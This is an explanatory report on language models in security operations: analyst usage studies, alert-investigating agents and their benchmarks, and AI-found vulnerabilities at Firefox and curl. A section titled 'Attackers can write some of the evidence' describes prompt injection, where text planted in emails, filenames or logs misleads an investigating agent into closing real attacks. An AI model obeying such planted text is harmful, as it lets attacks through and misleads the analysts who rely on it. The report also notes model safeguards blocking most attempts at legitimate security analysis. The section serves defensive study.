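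About 31% of the queries were about computer commands, most often requests to explain what a command did. Another 22% were requests for help with writing, such as "make this better", and 11% were about code, scripts or search patterns. Of the 532 conversations with more than one query, three quarters had only two or three.

Use grew from fewer than 10 queries a day in the first summer to more than 30 in early 2024, but a few people accounted for most of it. One analyst sent about 600 queries, while 34 of the 45 analysts used the model only lightly. Thirteen stopped after a month or two. Most of them showed no sign of frustration, though one stopped after two wrong answers in a row and another after the model refused a request.

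Only 4% of queries asked for a verdict, such as whether something was malicious. Singh and colleagues conclude that analysts wanted evidence and preferred to make the decision themselves. That may be right, but the analysts had little reason to ask for verdicts, since the model couldn't see the surrounding logs. They may also have received verdicts without asking, because GPT-4 often inferred the purpose of a pasted command and pointed out suspicious behaviour. An analyst who reads such an answer is as exposed to automation bias as one who asked for a verdict.

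The researchers had no data on performance, such as triage speed, false alarms, or whether the model's answers and the analysts' decisions were correct. Repeated use suggests that some analysts found the chatbot helpful, but they may have overestimated how much it helped. Participants in Microsoft's trial believed that Copilot had saved them far more time than it had. Singh and colleagues add that some people may have used the model because it was new.

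### Tools built inside a SOC

In each of two 2026 projects, PhD students joined a security operations center (SOC), worked as analysts and built tools with their colleagues there. The projects have two researchers in common.

*A Sociotechnical, Practitioner-Centered Approach to Technology Adoption in Cybersecurity Operations* (Hahn, Mamoon and colleagues, 2026) describes six months at a multinational company in 2025. Students built one tool to draft reports on an incident's root cause, one to write log searches, and one to find machines that had stopped reporting to the security platform.

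The search tool made work harder at first. It had learned mostly from examples on a vendor's website and filled in searches with generic or invented values, which a better model might have avoided. It improved once analysts could paste in the relevant logs and the SOC's director told them to contribute searches from their own cases. The machine-finding tool had a problem that a better model would not have fixed. It needed permission to query internal systems by itself, but the company's AI governance team never approved this, so analysts had to keep feeding it data by hand.

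Analysts said that the root-cause tool saved a lot of time, and a new recruit reported using it to start investigations. Nobody timed the work with and without the tools. *Non-Disruptive Disruption*, a workshop paper by Hahn, Mamoon and colleagues on the same fieldwork, reports that a month after the students left, two of three analysts said the tools were still in use.

Banstola and colleagues kept much better records at their university SOC. Their agent looks up the evidence for an alert and drafts the report. Experienced analysts got access to it in the spring of 2026, and six of them had used it on 108 tickets by the end of July. Three of the six handled 100 of those tickets.

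For the first four weeks, hardly anyone used the agent. Its reports gave the result of each lookup as text, and analysts didn't trust text written by a model. One repeated every lookup by hand, which cancelled out the benefit. The researchers then had the software attach a screenshot of each source page, as analysts did in their own reports. In the last four weeks of the study, analysts ran 48% of the SOC's tickets through the agent. The researchers credit the screenshots for much of the increase, although they also changed the report's layout and analysts had had more time to get used to the tool. A screenshot lets an analyst confirm what a lookup returned, but not whether the agent should have looked somewhere else.

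Analysts' daily work changed from gathering evidence to reviewing the agent's draft. They reused its text, in whole or in part, in 91% of tickets, but their final verdict matched the agent's in only 67%. In most of the mismatches, the agent was unsure and the analyst made a decision. The agent called 40 tickets uncertain, and analysts closed 26 of those as benign. Fifteen of the 26 involved the same tunnelling service, which looks suspicious in isolation but is ordinary on a network full of students' own devices. The analysts knew this, but the agent had no way to look it up. In seven other tickets, the agent's verdict was malicious and the analyst's was benign. The researchers considered one of these a clear mistake by the agent and the other six matters of judgement.

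Any missed attacks would be among the 38 tickets that the agent called benign. The published counts imply that analysts closed all 38 as benign. The agent may have been right each time, but analysts in Microsoft's phishing trial missed far more attacks when an agent had cleared them, and the same could have happened here. Banstola and colleagues did not have anyone independent re-examine the tickets, so their data can't show whether any attacks were missed. One analyst caught an invented web address by asking the agent where it had come from, which is some evidence that analysts stayed alert, but they sent the agent a follow-up message on only 17 of the 108 tickets.

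The evidence on time is also mixed. The three main users closed tickets in a median of 7.6, 9.9 and 20.6 minutes with the agent. Before the deployment, the first had estimated that a usual ticket took about 15 minutes without it, and the second had estimated 10 to 20. The third had estimated 8 minutes for a routine ticket and 20 to 30 for a complex one, so the agent may have saved this analyst no time. The researchers estimated an overall saving of 30–50%, based partly on what the analysts said afterwards. The measured times include interruptions, which would hide some of the benefit. But the analysts chose which tickets to give the agent and may have picked the easier ones.

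One analyst said the agent left more time to analyse tickets in depth. Towards the end, the same analyst said, "I don't work tickets without the Companion." That is a success for adoption, but it also means the analyst was getting little practice at working without the agent.

Both projects hosted small models themselves to avoid sending sensitive data to an outside provider. The university ran its model on a machine inside its SOC, and the company used part of a cloud provider's processor. These models were much weaker than the leading commercial ones, so the error rates are likely to become outdated quickly. The need for checkable evidence and for permission to access internal data will probably last longer.

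### What practitioners say about use and trust

Two further studies cover many more organisations but rely on what people say. *Like a Hammer, It Can Build, It Can Break* (Nath, Huang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 892 posts from Reddit cybersecurity forums, written between December 2022 and September 2025. *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* interviewed 25 people from 17 organisations, in interviews that ran until April 2026.

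Of 373 Reddit posts that discussed adoption, 54% described active use and another 33% described interest or evaluation. These are not adoption rates for the industry, because Reddit users tend to be keener on new technology than their colleagues and the researchers could not verify anyone's job. The interviews can't be used to estimate a rate either, because only people who had used a language model could take part.

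General-purpose models such as ChatGPT appeared in 51.5% of the posts about active use, and products made for security in 18.5%. Many interviewees found general models too generic and wanted tools with more information about security and their own networks, which suggests that the wider use of general models doesn't reflect a preference for them. One manager's model kept flagging the nightly backups as possible data theft. On Reddit, too, people who were still evaluating tools mentioned security products about twice as often as general ones. Nath and colleagues suggest that general models are used more because an analyst can try a chatbot alone on a small task, whereas a security platform requires a purchase and access to company data.

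People mostly used the tools for modest tasks. Scripts and log searches accounted for 28% of posts about active use and reports for 26%, compared with 18% for triage and incident response. Only five posts described tools handling routine work fully autonomously. Experiences varied widely. One analyst wrote that triage time had fallen from about 45 minutes to less than two, while another complained that correcting the tool took nearly four times as much effort as dealing with incidents. In 20 posts, people said that they or their organisations had evaluated a tool such as Security Copilot but not adopted it, mainly because of its performance and cost. Microsoft's 2024 estimate would leave out most such teams because it counted only companies that had run Copilot at least 200 times.

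All but one of the 25 interviewees distrusted model providers with their data, yet 19 used commercial cloud models at work. Many felt that competitors and attackers left them no choice. Most wanted models to assist with security decisions, not make them, though the security chief of one very large company had already automated part of the response to "impossible traveller" alerts, which fire when one account logs in from two distant places within a short time.

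The interviewees worried more about over-reliance than about any other risk they discussed, including invented answers. A few admitted that they did not always check a model's output. One manager predicted that people would keep skipping reviews because the model had been right so far, until it was making decisions that no one had agreed to let it make. A security chief said, "We went from chasing ghosts to missed attacks." Because a missed attack is so much worse than a false alarm, most interviewees wanted models to err on the side of raising alarms. These fears are informed, but they don't show how many attacks were missed.

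### Missed attacks, workload and staffing

Neither Microsoft's studies nor the work inside SOCs measured how many real attacks security teams missed before and after adoption. As a first step, Banstola and colleagues suggest hiring independent analysts to redo some of the tickets. That would expose attacks that both the agent and the original analyst missed, as long as the logs contained the evidence. A SOC could also stage its own attacks and record how many its analysts catch with and without the tool.

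Saving time on each ticket does not necessarily reduce a team's workload or make its organisation safer. Bono and colleagues cite a 2023 estimate from Vectra AI, a security vendor, that as many as 67% of incidents go unresolved. A team with such a backlog could use the time it saves to investigate more incidents. Its analysts would be as busy as before, but the organisation might be safer. Another team could save the same time and cut staff, with no gain in protection. To tell these cases apart, researchers would need to track the backlog, working hours and headcount, and none of these field studies did.

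The evidence on staffing consists only of predictions. Many of the Reddit posters expected models to reduce or replace entry-level work and experienced staff to move into supervising the models. Some interviewees argued that only experts can reliably spot a model's mistakes. If both groups are right, SOCs will need experienced reviewers but will cut the routine work that has traditionally given analysts that experience.

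## How well do models investigate alerts on their own?

Agents can already gather the evidence for a routine alert and draft a usable report. The published tests provide much less support for letting them close alerts without a human check. Most of those tests used models from 2025 or earlier, and newer models would probably score higher. But even a better model will lack information about what is normal in a particular organisation unless someone provides it, and attackers can still write to the logs it reads.

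### From alert to report

An investigating agent is a language model running in a loop. The surrounding software gives it the alert, a list of tools and instructions based on the SOC's usual procedure. The model picks a tool, such as a log search, to get the information it needs. The software runs the search and returns the result, and the model chooses its next step. The loop ends when the model gives a verdict and writes its report, or when it reaches a step limit.

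In *Experiences of Using Agentic AI to Fill Tooling Gaps*, Banstola, Al Faisal and Ou (2026) traced this loop on a real alert at their university SOC. They used an early version of the agent that analysts there later used on 108 tickets. A sensor had matched traffic from an internal machine to the signature of a known backdoor. The agent found the connection in the network logs, then looked up the outside domain on VirusTotal, where 17 of 95 security products flagged it. Following the analysts' usual routine, the agent ran three more searches and identified the device and its owner. It reported that the machine was probably compromised and recommended isolating it and blocking the domain.

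On another ticket, the alert warned of an attempted attack on a web server's database. The agent made a mistake that a junior analyst might also make by trusting the alert's label and the VirusTotal results. It called the traffic malicious and recommended isolating the server. When a researcher told it to check the actual traffic, it found a request for an ordinary image with "Reverse(1)" in its filename and changed its verdict to a likely false alarm.

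The two researchers who built the agent also timed themselves on eight real tickets, handling each one both by hand and with the agent. The agent cut the total time from 105 minutes to 68, a 36% reduction. It saved 56% on the four tickets they did by hand first, but only 4% on the four they did with the agent first, because they worked faster on a ticket they had already handled. Alternating the order should roughly cancel this effect in the total, but eight tickets timed by the agent's own builders are weak evidence.

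### From 0% to 93%

An agent's verdict depends heavily on what it can look up. *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts* (Eilertsen, Mavroeidis and Grov, 2026) tested this in Norway with four fairly small models, including GPT-5 mini. The researchers invented an alert with only the text "Suspicious behaviour" and paired it with half an hour of a web server's logs. They used one version in which an attacker was probing the server and guessing passwords, and another with no known attack.

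In the control condition, the model saw only the alert and a statistical overview of the network events. In the full workflow, it could also choose from prepared log queries, write one of its own and search text logs for keywords. A second call to the model summarised the results. A third gave a verdict of malicious, benign or uncertain, or asked for one more round of searches. Each model ran 100 times in each condition, which gives these totals:

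| Logs | Could the model query them? | Malicious | Benign | Uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | No | 0 | 136 | 264 |
| Attack | Yes | 370 | 7 | 23 |
| No attack | No | 0 | 177 | 223 |
| No attack | Yes | 2 | 226 | 172 |

Detection rose from 0% to 93%, but the 0% makes the control condition look worse than it was. About two thirds of the verdicts on the attack in that condition were "uncertain", a sensible response to an alert with no details.

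The false-alarm rate depends on what happens to uncertain verdicts. With log queries, the models called only 0.5% of the harmless runs malicious. But if a person also has to check every uncertain verdict, 44% of the harmless runs need human review. GPT-5 mini called every attack run malicious and every harmless run uncertain, so the team would have had to check every run.

All 400 attack runs used the same half hour of logs, so the result shows how reliably the models recognised one attack and gives little evidence about other kinds. This attack was also fairly easy to find, because the logs contained 286 failed logins for a single user and the models were told to look for repeated login failures.

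### Why agents close real attacks

Tsegai and colleagues replayed 1,247 alerts to agents, which missed many more attacks. They built five common agent designs on GPT-4.1, and each closed at least 40% of the attack alerts. The simplest design, which made up to three tool calls and then gave a verdict, did best.

The transcripts suggest several reasons. The agents tended to treat an empty search result as a sign that nothing was wrong, although it may only mean that they searched in the wrong place. When none of an agent's searches returned any records, four of the five designs closed at least 88% of the attack alerts. Asking the model to review its own work made its verdicts less accurate. In one design, the review corrected 16 wrong verdicts but changed 79 right ones to wrong, and in another it corrected 25 and changed 132 to wrong. The agents also made about as many searches before closing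 an alert as before escalating it, although wrongly closing an alert is worse than wrongly escalating one.

Tsegai and colleagues then designed a system to address these failures. One agent investigates and gives a verdict. A second agent challenges that verdict without seeing the first agent's private reasoning. A judge then decides or orders more searches, and it needs stronger evidence to close an alert than to escalate it. With the same underlying model, the share of attack alerts missed fell to 3%. The researchers developed this design after studying failures on the same alerts, so it may do worse on new ones.

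### Benchmarks with less and less help

*CyberSOCEval* (Deason, Bali and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from Meta and the security firm CrowdStrike, gives the model all the evidence it needs. Its malware section has 609 multiple-choice questions about records of malicious programs running on an isolated test machine. The models tested at launch answered 15–28% of these correctly. On separate questions about threat reports, they scored 43–53% when they read the pages as images and 5 to 10 points higher when they read extracted text.

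*CT0* (2026) reports a more recent malware score of 20% on 478 questions, from a base Qwen model with its step-by-step reasoning switched off. None of these scores covers the strongest models of late 2026. The marking is also strict, because a model has to select every correct option and no wrong ones. It can understand most of a record and still score zero.

*ExCyTIn-Bench* (Wu, Velazco and colleagues, 2025), from Microsoft and university researchers, requires the agent to find the evidence itself. The researchers simulated eight multi-stage attacks on a fictional company and collected 57 tables of its logs. The agent starts with an alert and some context, and has up to 25 steps to answer a specific question by querying the tables. A correct answer earns one point, and a wrong answer can earn part of a point if the agent identifies an earlier link in the chain of evidence.

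GPT-5 led with 56.2% when Microsoft (2025) announced the benchmark in October 2025, as SC Media reported. The 2026 version of the paper puts Claude Opus 4.5 first with 60.6% and GPT-5.1 second with 58.2%, both about twice GPT-4o's 29.3%. Anthropic has since released several successors to Opus 4.5, so the best current models may well score higher. The scores include partial credit, so they are not the share of questions answered correctly.

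Wu and colleagues also varied which logs GPT-4o could search. It scored 0.26 with both alerts and raw logs, 0.21 with raw logs alone and 0.46 with alerts alone. The questions came from the alert tables, which explains some of the difference. But the result also suggests that an agent that does well with alerts may do much worse on an attack that triggered none.

*Cyber Defense Benchmark* (Chona, Kozlov and Kumar, 2026) tested agents without a starting alert or hints. The agents had to find the times of malicious events among 75,000 to 135,000 Windows log records. The best of five models, Claude Opus 4.6, flagged an average of 3.8% of the malicious events.

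That result is poor, but a real analyst does not need to find every event before responding. Opus 4.6 found at least half of the events in 5 of 13 categories of attacker behaviour, so a few categories with very many events may have lowered the average. Simbian, the vendor behind the benchmark, told SecurityBrief that its own system achieves 95% accuracy at customer sites, but that figure is not comparable with the benchmark result because it comes from a different task.

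### When attacks are rare

A model can achieve a high detection rate by flagging nearly everything. In *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations*, Anand, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) split system logs into chunks and asked five models from 2025 to judge each chunk. All five models caught all five attacks in logs from a large US defence research dataset, but GPT-5 also flagged 8% of the harmless chunks, and Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged 80%. An attack counted as caught if the model flagged any of its chunks, so a model that flagged 80% of chunks at random would catch almost every attack.

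The base-rate problem applies to agents too. The published scores for Tsegai and colleagues' redesigned system imply that it caught 218 of 225 attack alerts and wrongly escalated about 12 of 1,022 harmless ones. On that benchmark, 95% of its escalations were real. Now suppose it had the same error rates at the Illinois SOC, on a day with 100,000 alerts of which 10 came from successful attacks:

real alerts escalated = 10 × 218/225 ≈ 10

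false alarms = 99,990 × 12/1,022 ≈ 1,170

Fewer than 1% of the escalations would be real. Checking the false alarms at ten minutes each would take nearly 200 hours, and nine people working eight-hour shifts have only 72 hours between them. The team would have far too much work even though the agent had removed almost 99% of the queue. Grouping repeated alerts would help a great deal, but a SOC still needs to know an agent's false-alarm rate on the SOC's own traffic before buying it.

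### From benchmark to working SOC

Agents often lack facts about the organisation that its analysts already know, as happened when the university's agent dealt with the tunnelling service. A benchmark with a fictional company can't test this well, because the company has no analysts who have learned on the job what is normal there.

What counts as normal also changes over time, even within one SOC. In *Cybersecurity Detection Classification with Reasoning-enabled Language Models*, Khanna, Nandan and colleagues (2026) trained a model for CrowdStrike on 388,336 real alerts that analysts had labelled. It correctly classified 82.6% of a further 42,686 alerts. A second model estimated how likely each verdict was to be correct, so that the system could close alerts only when that likelihood was high.

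Analysts told the researchers they would accept automatic closing if 98% of the closed alerts were harmless. The researchers chose a confidence threshold that met this standard on two weeks of alerts. On the test set, from the following week, only 90.8% of the closed alerts were harmless, so about one in 11 was malicious instead of one in 50. A SOC that checked its agent only before deployment could miss a drop like this.

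The volume of logs is another obstacle. In one of Anand and colleagues' scenarios, five minutes of activity on a test machine produced 1.2 million log lines. Converting them to a more compact format reduced them to about 5,200, but the researchers still had to give them to the models 400 at a time.

Thorough investigations can also be expensive. *Choose your fighter*, by the security research group Cisco Talos, tested 66 combinations of model and reasoning setting on 48 megabytes of logs. GPT-5.6 Sol at its top setting scored highest, with 96 out of 100, but a review by four copies of the model took 34 minutes and cost $55. At that price, investigating 100 alerts a day would cost about $2 million a year. The cheapest option in the top ten cost 39 cents but scored 58. More reasoning tended to cost more, but it sometimes lowered the score.

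The Talos costs are more informative than the scores. The models had to judge whether the logs were real or synthetic, and all of them were synthetic, so a model that always answered "synthetic" would have scored well. A SOC also can't rely on a model whose safeguards may block it from examining an attack. Talos dropped Anthropic's Fable from the comparison because safeguards blocked 21 of 31 attempts, even on an account with relaxed restrictions for security professionals.

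It is also not always clear which verdict is right. Khanna and colleagues graded models against analysts' decisions, so a model that spotted an attack the analysts had missed would be marked wrong. Tsegai and colleagues treated an alert as harmless if it matched no recorded attack step. Three of their attack alerts were identical to harmless log lines except for times and process numbers. No agent could tell these apart by reading the line alone, though the surrounding activity might help.

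### Attackers can write some of the evidence

Attackers can plant text in the emails, file names, usernames and web addresses that an agent reads. Because the language model receives this text together with its instructions, it may mistake the planted text for an instruction, a problem known as prompt injection. An attacker could also plant a false but innocent explanation for suspicious activity. This kind of deception works on people too, but one agent may handle thousands of alerts, so a trick that works once could keep working until somebody notices.

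There is little evidence on how often such tricks would succeed against a SOC's agent. Anand and colleagues' benchmark excludes attacks designed to evade language models, and Eilertsen and colleagues leave prompt injection to future work. Ndichu and colleagues surveyed the wider field and list resistance to manipulation among its persistent gaps. *OpenSec* (2026) is a rare benchmark devoted to how incident-response agents handle adversarial evidence. The other tests mostly involved attackers who were not trying to fool a language model, so miss rates could be higher against attackers who are.

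Read-only access limits the damage a misled agent can do, since the agent can't delete files or change anyone's privileges. But it can still recommend closing an alert about a real attack, and analysts often accept such recommendations. A second agent that challenges the first may catch some of these mistakes, but it reads the same evidence and could be misled by the same text.

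## How good are models at finding real vulnerabilities?

Models now find real vulnerabilities in large numbers, even in software that experts have tested for years. They improved greatly between mid-2025 and spring 2026, though it is hard to say how much any one model contributed. An agent can often test a suspected flaw by running the program and trying to make it crash. This is an advantage over alert triage, where an agent can rarely prove that an alert is harmless.

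### Making the program fail

*CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes how an agent tested a program that reads image files. The agent had a short description of the flaw, which occurred when one section of an MNG image file was less than five bytes long. It searched the source code for the function that reads such files, worked out the section's layout and found a sample file. Its first malformed file had no effect, but the program crashed after the agent added one byte.

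The researchers had built the program with a sanitizer, a tool that adds checks to memory operations and stops the program when a check fails. Without those checks, the program might have read the wrong memory and kept running. Maintainers can run an input that triggers a flaw, called a proof of concept, rather than having to assess an argument that the flaw exists.

An agent that isn't given a description of a vulnerability has to start from its own guess that one exists. Engineers at Mozilla, which makes Firefox, supplied that starting point by telling a model that a certain part of the code contained a bug and asking for a test that triggered it. The claim might be false, but it prompted the model to keep looking.

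The older method, fuzzing, feeds a program huge numbers of random inputs and waits for a crash. Google's OSS-Fuzz service has found more than 13,000 vulnerabilities in over 1,000 open-source projects this way since 2016. But fuzzing can be slow. Wang and colleagues cite a median of 324 days to expose a flaw in those projects. Chauvin points out in *Vulnerabilities and exploits* that fuzzing also takes a lot of work to set up, so many important programs get little coverage.

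A fuzzer can run a faulty line of code without triggering the fault. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Launches Project Glasswing* reports that an Anthropic model found a 16-year-old flaw in a line of the video software FFmpeg that automated tools had run five million times. A Firefox bug shows how this can happen. A web page can set a table cell to extend over all the remaining rows. If more than 65,535 rows remained, the number no longer fitted in the 16 bits that Firefox had set aside for it. Random inputs are very unlikely to combine that setting with so many rows, but a model that reads the code can find the limit and write a table that exceeds it.

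### From under 20% to over 85%

Wang and colleagues built the CyberGym benchmark from 1,507 past vulnerabilities in 188 projects. An AI agent gets a description of a flaw and the code from before the fix. It succeeds if it produces an input that crashes the old version but not the repaired one.

In the main 2025 comparison, Claude Sonnet 4 scored highest, at 17.9%. GPT-5 reached 22.0% on a smaller set of tasks when it could reason at length. In 2026, Anthropic reported 66.6% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 83.1% for Claude Mythos Preview, as TechSpot noted. By June, OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026) reported 85.6% for GPT-5.5-Cyber.

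These scores measure how often a model can reproduce a known flaw from a description, which is easier than finding an unknown one. When Wang and colleagues withheld the description, GPT-4.1 reproduced only 3.5% of the flaws. CyberGym also no longer separates the best models well. In *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), Epoch AI estimates that about 5% of the descriptions are too vague to identify the intended flaw, and suspects that the highest score achievable in practice is below 95%.

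*CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026) is a better test of discovery. It gave agents the code of a project with a known past flaw, but no description of the flaw. With limits of $10 and 90 minutes per task, GPT-5.4 produced a crash in 67.9% of 920 tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 47.4% and Opus 4.6 in 39.7%. The scores also depended on the software around the model. In an earlier round, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 18.1% with Anthropic's agent software and 9.3% with an open-source alternative that read whole files into the model's limited memory.

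Any crash counted as a success, and the agents often found a different flaw from the recorded one. GPT-5.4 found and repaired some flaw in 65.9% of tasks, but its repair stopped the recorded flaw in only 22.2% of tasks. Any real flaw is worth finding, but these results suggest that a single search misses many others.

Memorised answers probably don't explain much of the progress. In tests by Shi and colleagues, Opus 4.5 did about equally well on flaws that became public before and after its training data ended. A bigger limitation is that both benchmarks cover only memory errors in C and C++ programs, because sanitizers can detect those automatically. They leave out flaws that don't cause a crash, such as a website showing one customer another customer's records. CERT-EU's *AI is changing the economics of vulnerability discovery. Defenders should adapt now* describes agents that test live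 applications and consistently find exploitable flaws, but gives no counts.

### From worthless reports to useful ones

Maintainers first encountered AI bug-finding as a nuisance. Asking a model to find a "problem" in some code takes almost no effort, but showing that the problem isn't real can take a maintainer hours. During 2025, false reports like these flooded curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, which paid a bounty for valid reports until the end of January 2026. But curl's lead maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, also knew of more than a hundred good AI-assisted reports that had led to corrections, according to a news report quoted in Tsai's *curl Removes Bug Bounties*.

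In March, curl resumed taking reports through the bug-reporting platform HackerOne, and their quality improved sharply. Stenberg (2026) wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* that "the slop situation is not a problem anymore" and that almost every report now involved AI. By May, curl was receiving more than one report a day, double the 2025 rate, according to a post by Stenberg quoted in Willison (2026), *The pressure*.

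The Internet Security Research Group (ISRG), a non-profit, describes the same shift. It says that in 2025 there was a good chance that most AI reports to an open-source project were junk, but that in 2026 a report probably points to a real bug, though it often gets the severity wrong. The evidence from Linux kernel maintainers is weak by itself, but it agrees with what curl, ISRG and Mozilla report. daily.dev's *High-Quality Chaos*, a summary of Stenberg's post, mentions an informal poll that found the same trend at dozens of projects, including the kernel.

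Useful reports don't always describe vulnerabilities. According to the same summary, curl confirmed about 15–16% of reports as vulnerabilities, and many of the rest described ordinary bugs. In one April week, according to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] April 11, 2026*, the project confirmed one of seven reports, and several recent rejections were cases of unclear documentation.

The quality of AI reports did not improve everywhere at once. CERT-EU reports that HackerOne suspended new submissions to its Internet Bug Bounty in April, after a mix of genuine and poor AI reports overwhelmed the people who check reports and fix the bugs. In June, OpenAI still described many of the reports reaching maintainers as low-quality false positives, though it was launching a programme to filter them at the time.

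### Firefox

The most detailed public account of a large AI bug hunt is Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026). Mozilla had earlier asked GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 to read risky code without running it, but they raised too many false alarms. In February 2026, Anthropic sent Mozilla bugs that its researchers had found. After fixing them, Mozilla built an agent system on top of its existing fuzzing machinery.

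Mozilla's engineers started by running small searches with Opus 4.6, watching the agent work and adjusting its instructions. They then ran many agents in parallel, each on its own temporary machine and assigned to a specific file. The wider system handled duplicates, triage and the release of fixes. When Mozilla got early access to Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had released only to selected organisations, it could simply swap in the new model.

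Mozilla had fixed 20 to 30 security bugs a month throughout 2025. The figure rose to 60–70 in February and March 2026, then to 423 in April:

| How Mozilla learned of the bug | Fixed in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, fixed in Firefox 150 | 271 |
| Mythos Preview, fixed in other releases | about 37 |
| Other models in the same system | about 37 |
| Fuzzing and other internal methods | about 37 |
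| Reports from outside Mozilla | 41 |

Mythos Preview accounted for nearly three quarters of the month's fixes. The comparison with Opus 4.6 is imperfect because Mozilla did not say how much code each model searched or how much it spent on each. Mozilla credits the improvement to both better models and better ways of directing them.

Of the 271 bugs in Firefox 150, Mozilla rated 180 high severity, 80 moderate and 11 low. "High" means that normal user behaviour, such as visiting a web page, could trigger the bug. Mozilla doesn't require a working attack for this rating. To save the time needed to build one, it goes by the kind of crash and assumes that any serious memory error might be exploitable.

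Most of the high-severity bugs could not compromise Firefox on their own. The browser runs each site's code in a sandbox, a process with restricted access to the rest of the computer, so an attacker usually has to chain several flaws. Some of the bugs Mozilla described let an attacker escape the sandbox, but only after taking control of the process inside it. The models also failed against some defences. In Mozilla's logs, they tried many times to escape by a route that an earlier design change had blocked.

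These results are easier to trust than most company reports because Mozilla doesn't sell the model and published detailed reports on 12 of the bugs for outsiders to examine. Counting CVE numbers would miss most of the bugs, however, because Mozilla grouped 316 internally found bugs in Firefox 150 under three CVE numbers.

Mozilla described the labour involved but did not say what it spent on the models. More than 100 people contributed code, and others triaged bugs, tested fixes and managed releases. A small project could run the same search but might struggle to deal with the results.

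### How much is due to one model?

The most prominent sceptic is the security writer Bruce Schneier. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (Schneier, 2026), published in June, he said it was "just not true" that Mythos was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities. He also found something "fishy" in Anthropic's figures from its wider scan of other people's software, and objected that the company would not release the details. A reader, Chris Drake, replied that without those details Schneier could not rule out the claim either.

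Drake and Schneier both have a point. A missing comparison doesn't show that the models are equal, but it is a good reason not to accept that one is far ahead. Schneier's earlier essay, *What Anthropic’s Mythos Means for the Future of Cybersecurity*, was more measured and called Mythos "a real but incremental step". It argued that models from five years before could not have found the same flaws, even if models from the year before could have.

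Epoch AI also concluded that Mythos's advantage in finding flaws was unclear. Among 21 notable organisations, the number of newly published high- and critical-severity vulnerabilities was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in credits to the effort, so some of the rise may be due to more searching.

Shi and colleagues' results show how much spending can matter. With the same $10 limit, the agent produced a crash in 24.9% of tasks with Opus 4.5 and 39.7% with Opus 4.6, although the second figure comes from a larger set of tasks. Removing the limit raised Opus 4.6's share to 66.3%, a larger gain than the one from switching models. The test did not include Mythos, so its advantage at a fixed budget remains unknown.

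Another reason for the large totals, according to Chauvin, who worked with Epoch AI on its review, is that nobody had ever searched most of the scanned code for vulnerabilities. Mythos therefore found easy ones that an earlier model might have found if someone had tried it. This can't fully explain the Firefox total, because Firefox had undergone years of fuzzing and expert review and had already been searched with Opus 4.6.

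The result for curl was much less impressive. Its maintainers had already used several AI scanners, and Mythos reported one low-severity vulnerability and, by Epoch AI's count, four false positives. Stenberg saw no evidence that its findings were better than those of earlier tools. Epoch AI took this as a sign that those tools had already found nearly everything Mythos could.

They had not found everything in curl, though. SecurityWeek's *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl* reports that the project soon fixed 18 more vulnerabilities found in a community effort, four of medium severity and 14 of low. Other models probably helped to find many of the 18, since almost every report to curl now involves AI. At least the 25-year-old vulnerability must have been in the code when Mythos searched it, so one clean scan, even with a leading model, is poor evidence that a program has no flaws left.

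Chauvin guesses that Mythos and earlier methods together found 70–80% of the severe vulnerabilities in the code they covered. The curl flaws don't contradict this guess, because none was severe, but nobody knows how many severe vulnerabilities that code contained.

### Do cheaper models find the same flaws?

Models find some real vulnerabilities. The security start-up AISLE claims that even small, freely available models can recognise several of the vulnerabilities that Anthropic used to demonstrate Mythos. But recognising a flaw is easier than finding it. The typical project in Shi and colleagues' benchmark has about 600,000 lines of code, and a model that flags the right line may also flag thousands of harmless ones.

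AISLE has stronger evidence from its own search system. CERT-EU credits AISLE with finding all 12 vulnerabilities in a January 2026 release of OpenSSL, encryption software that experts have audited heavily. That was about three months before Anthropic announced Mythos, so finding new flaws in well-studied code did not require Mythos.

Newer models have made searching even cheaper. In November 2026, Vals AI's *CyberBench leaderboard* (2026), which scores models on finding and patching security bugs, ranked Wonder first with 80.4% at $3.66 per task. MiMo V2.6 Flash scored 75.4% at $0.05 per task. A defender could run MiMo on about 70 tasks for the price of running Wonder on one. If real searches resemble the benchmark, defenders may gain more from searching more code with a cheaper model than from using the best one.

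Chauvin's argument supports the same conclusion, since severe flaws are often easy to spot once someone reads the right code. But Chauvin makes an exception for some types, including race conditions, which depend on the exact timing of events, and use-after-free errors, in which a program keeps using memory it has already released. At least five of Mozilla's 12 published examples are use-after-free errors, and some also depend on a race. Stronger models may therefore be worth their price for complicated software such as browsers, although Mozilla had already found an "impressive amount" of complex flaws with Opus 4.6.

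### Real bugs, inflated severity

False alarms have become less common, but models still often overstate the severity of bugs. *curl on OSS-Scanner* describes Stenberg's review of 45 findings from an AI scanning effort. Forty-one identified real problems, a very good rate by 2025 standards, but Stenberg described their severity as trivial.

Bugs are easy to overrate because a crash shows only that the code can fail, not that an attacker could cause the failure in normal use or gain anything from it. Stenberg notes that AI tools tend to find problems no user has ever run into, and some are unlikely to matter in practice. Several crashes can also come from the same flaw. When Wang and colleagues used GPT-5 to search current versions of open-source projects, it produced 56 crashes but only 22 distinct new vulnerabilities.

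Mythos raised fewer false alarms than earlier models and judged severity better, partly because it could often build a working exploit to test what a flaw allowed. Epoch AI thinks this was its clearest improvement. For a maintainer with little time, it may matter more than a longer list of bugs. Stenberg wrote that curl would have to reconsider taking part if OSS-Scanner's findings remained so trivial.

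## How much of what Project Glasswing found has been fixed?

By November 2026, open-source maintainers had fixed about one in eight of the flaws Anthropic reported to them through Project Glasswing. Those fixes amounted to less than 2% of everything Anthropic's models had flagged, though nobody outside Anthropic has checked most of the flagged items. Companies also used the project to search their own software, but outsiders can't tell what share of the flaws they found have been fixed.

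### Partners and open source

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026. It gave selected companies and open-source groups access to Mythos Preview so that they could fix important software before attackers got a similar model. Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects with the model. Most of the partners' work is not public, but Anthropic keeps a public record of its open-source scans.

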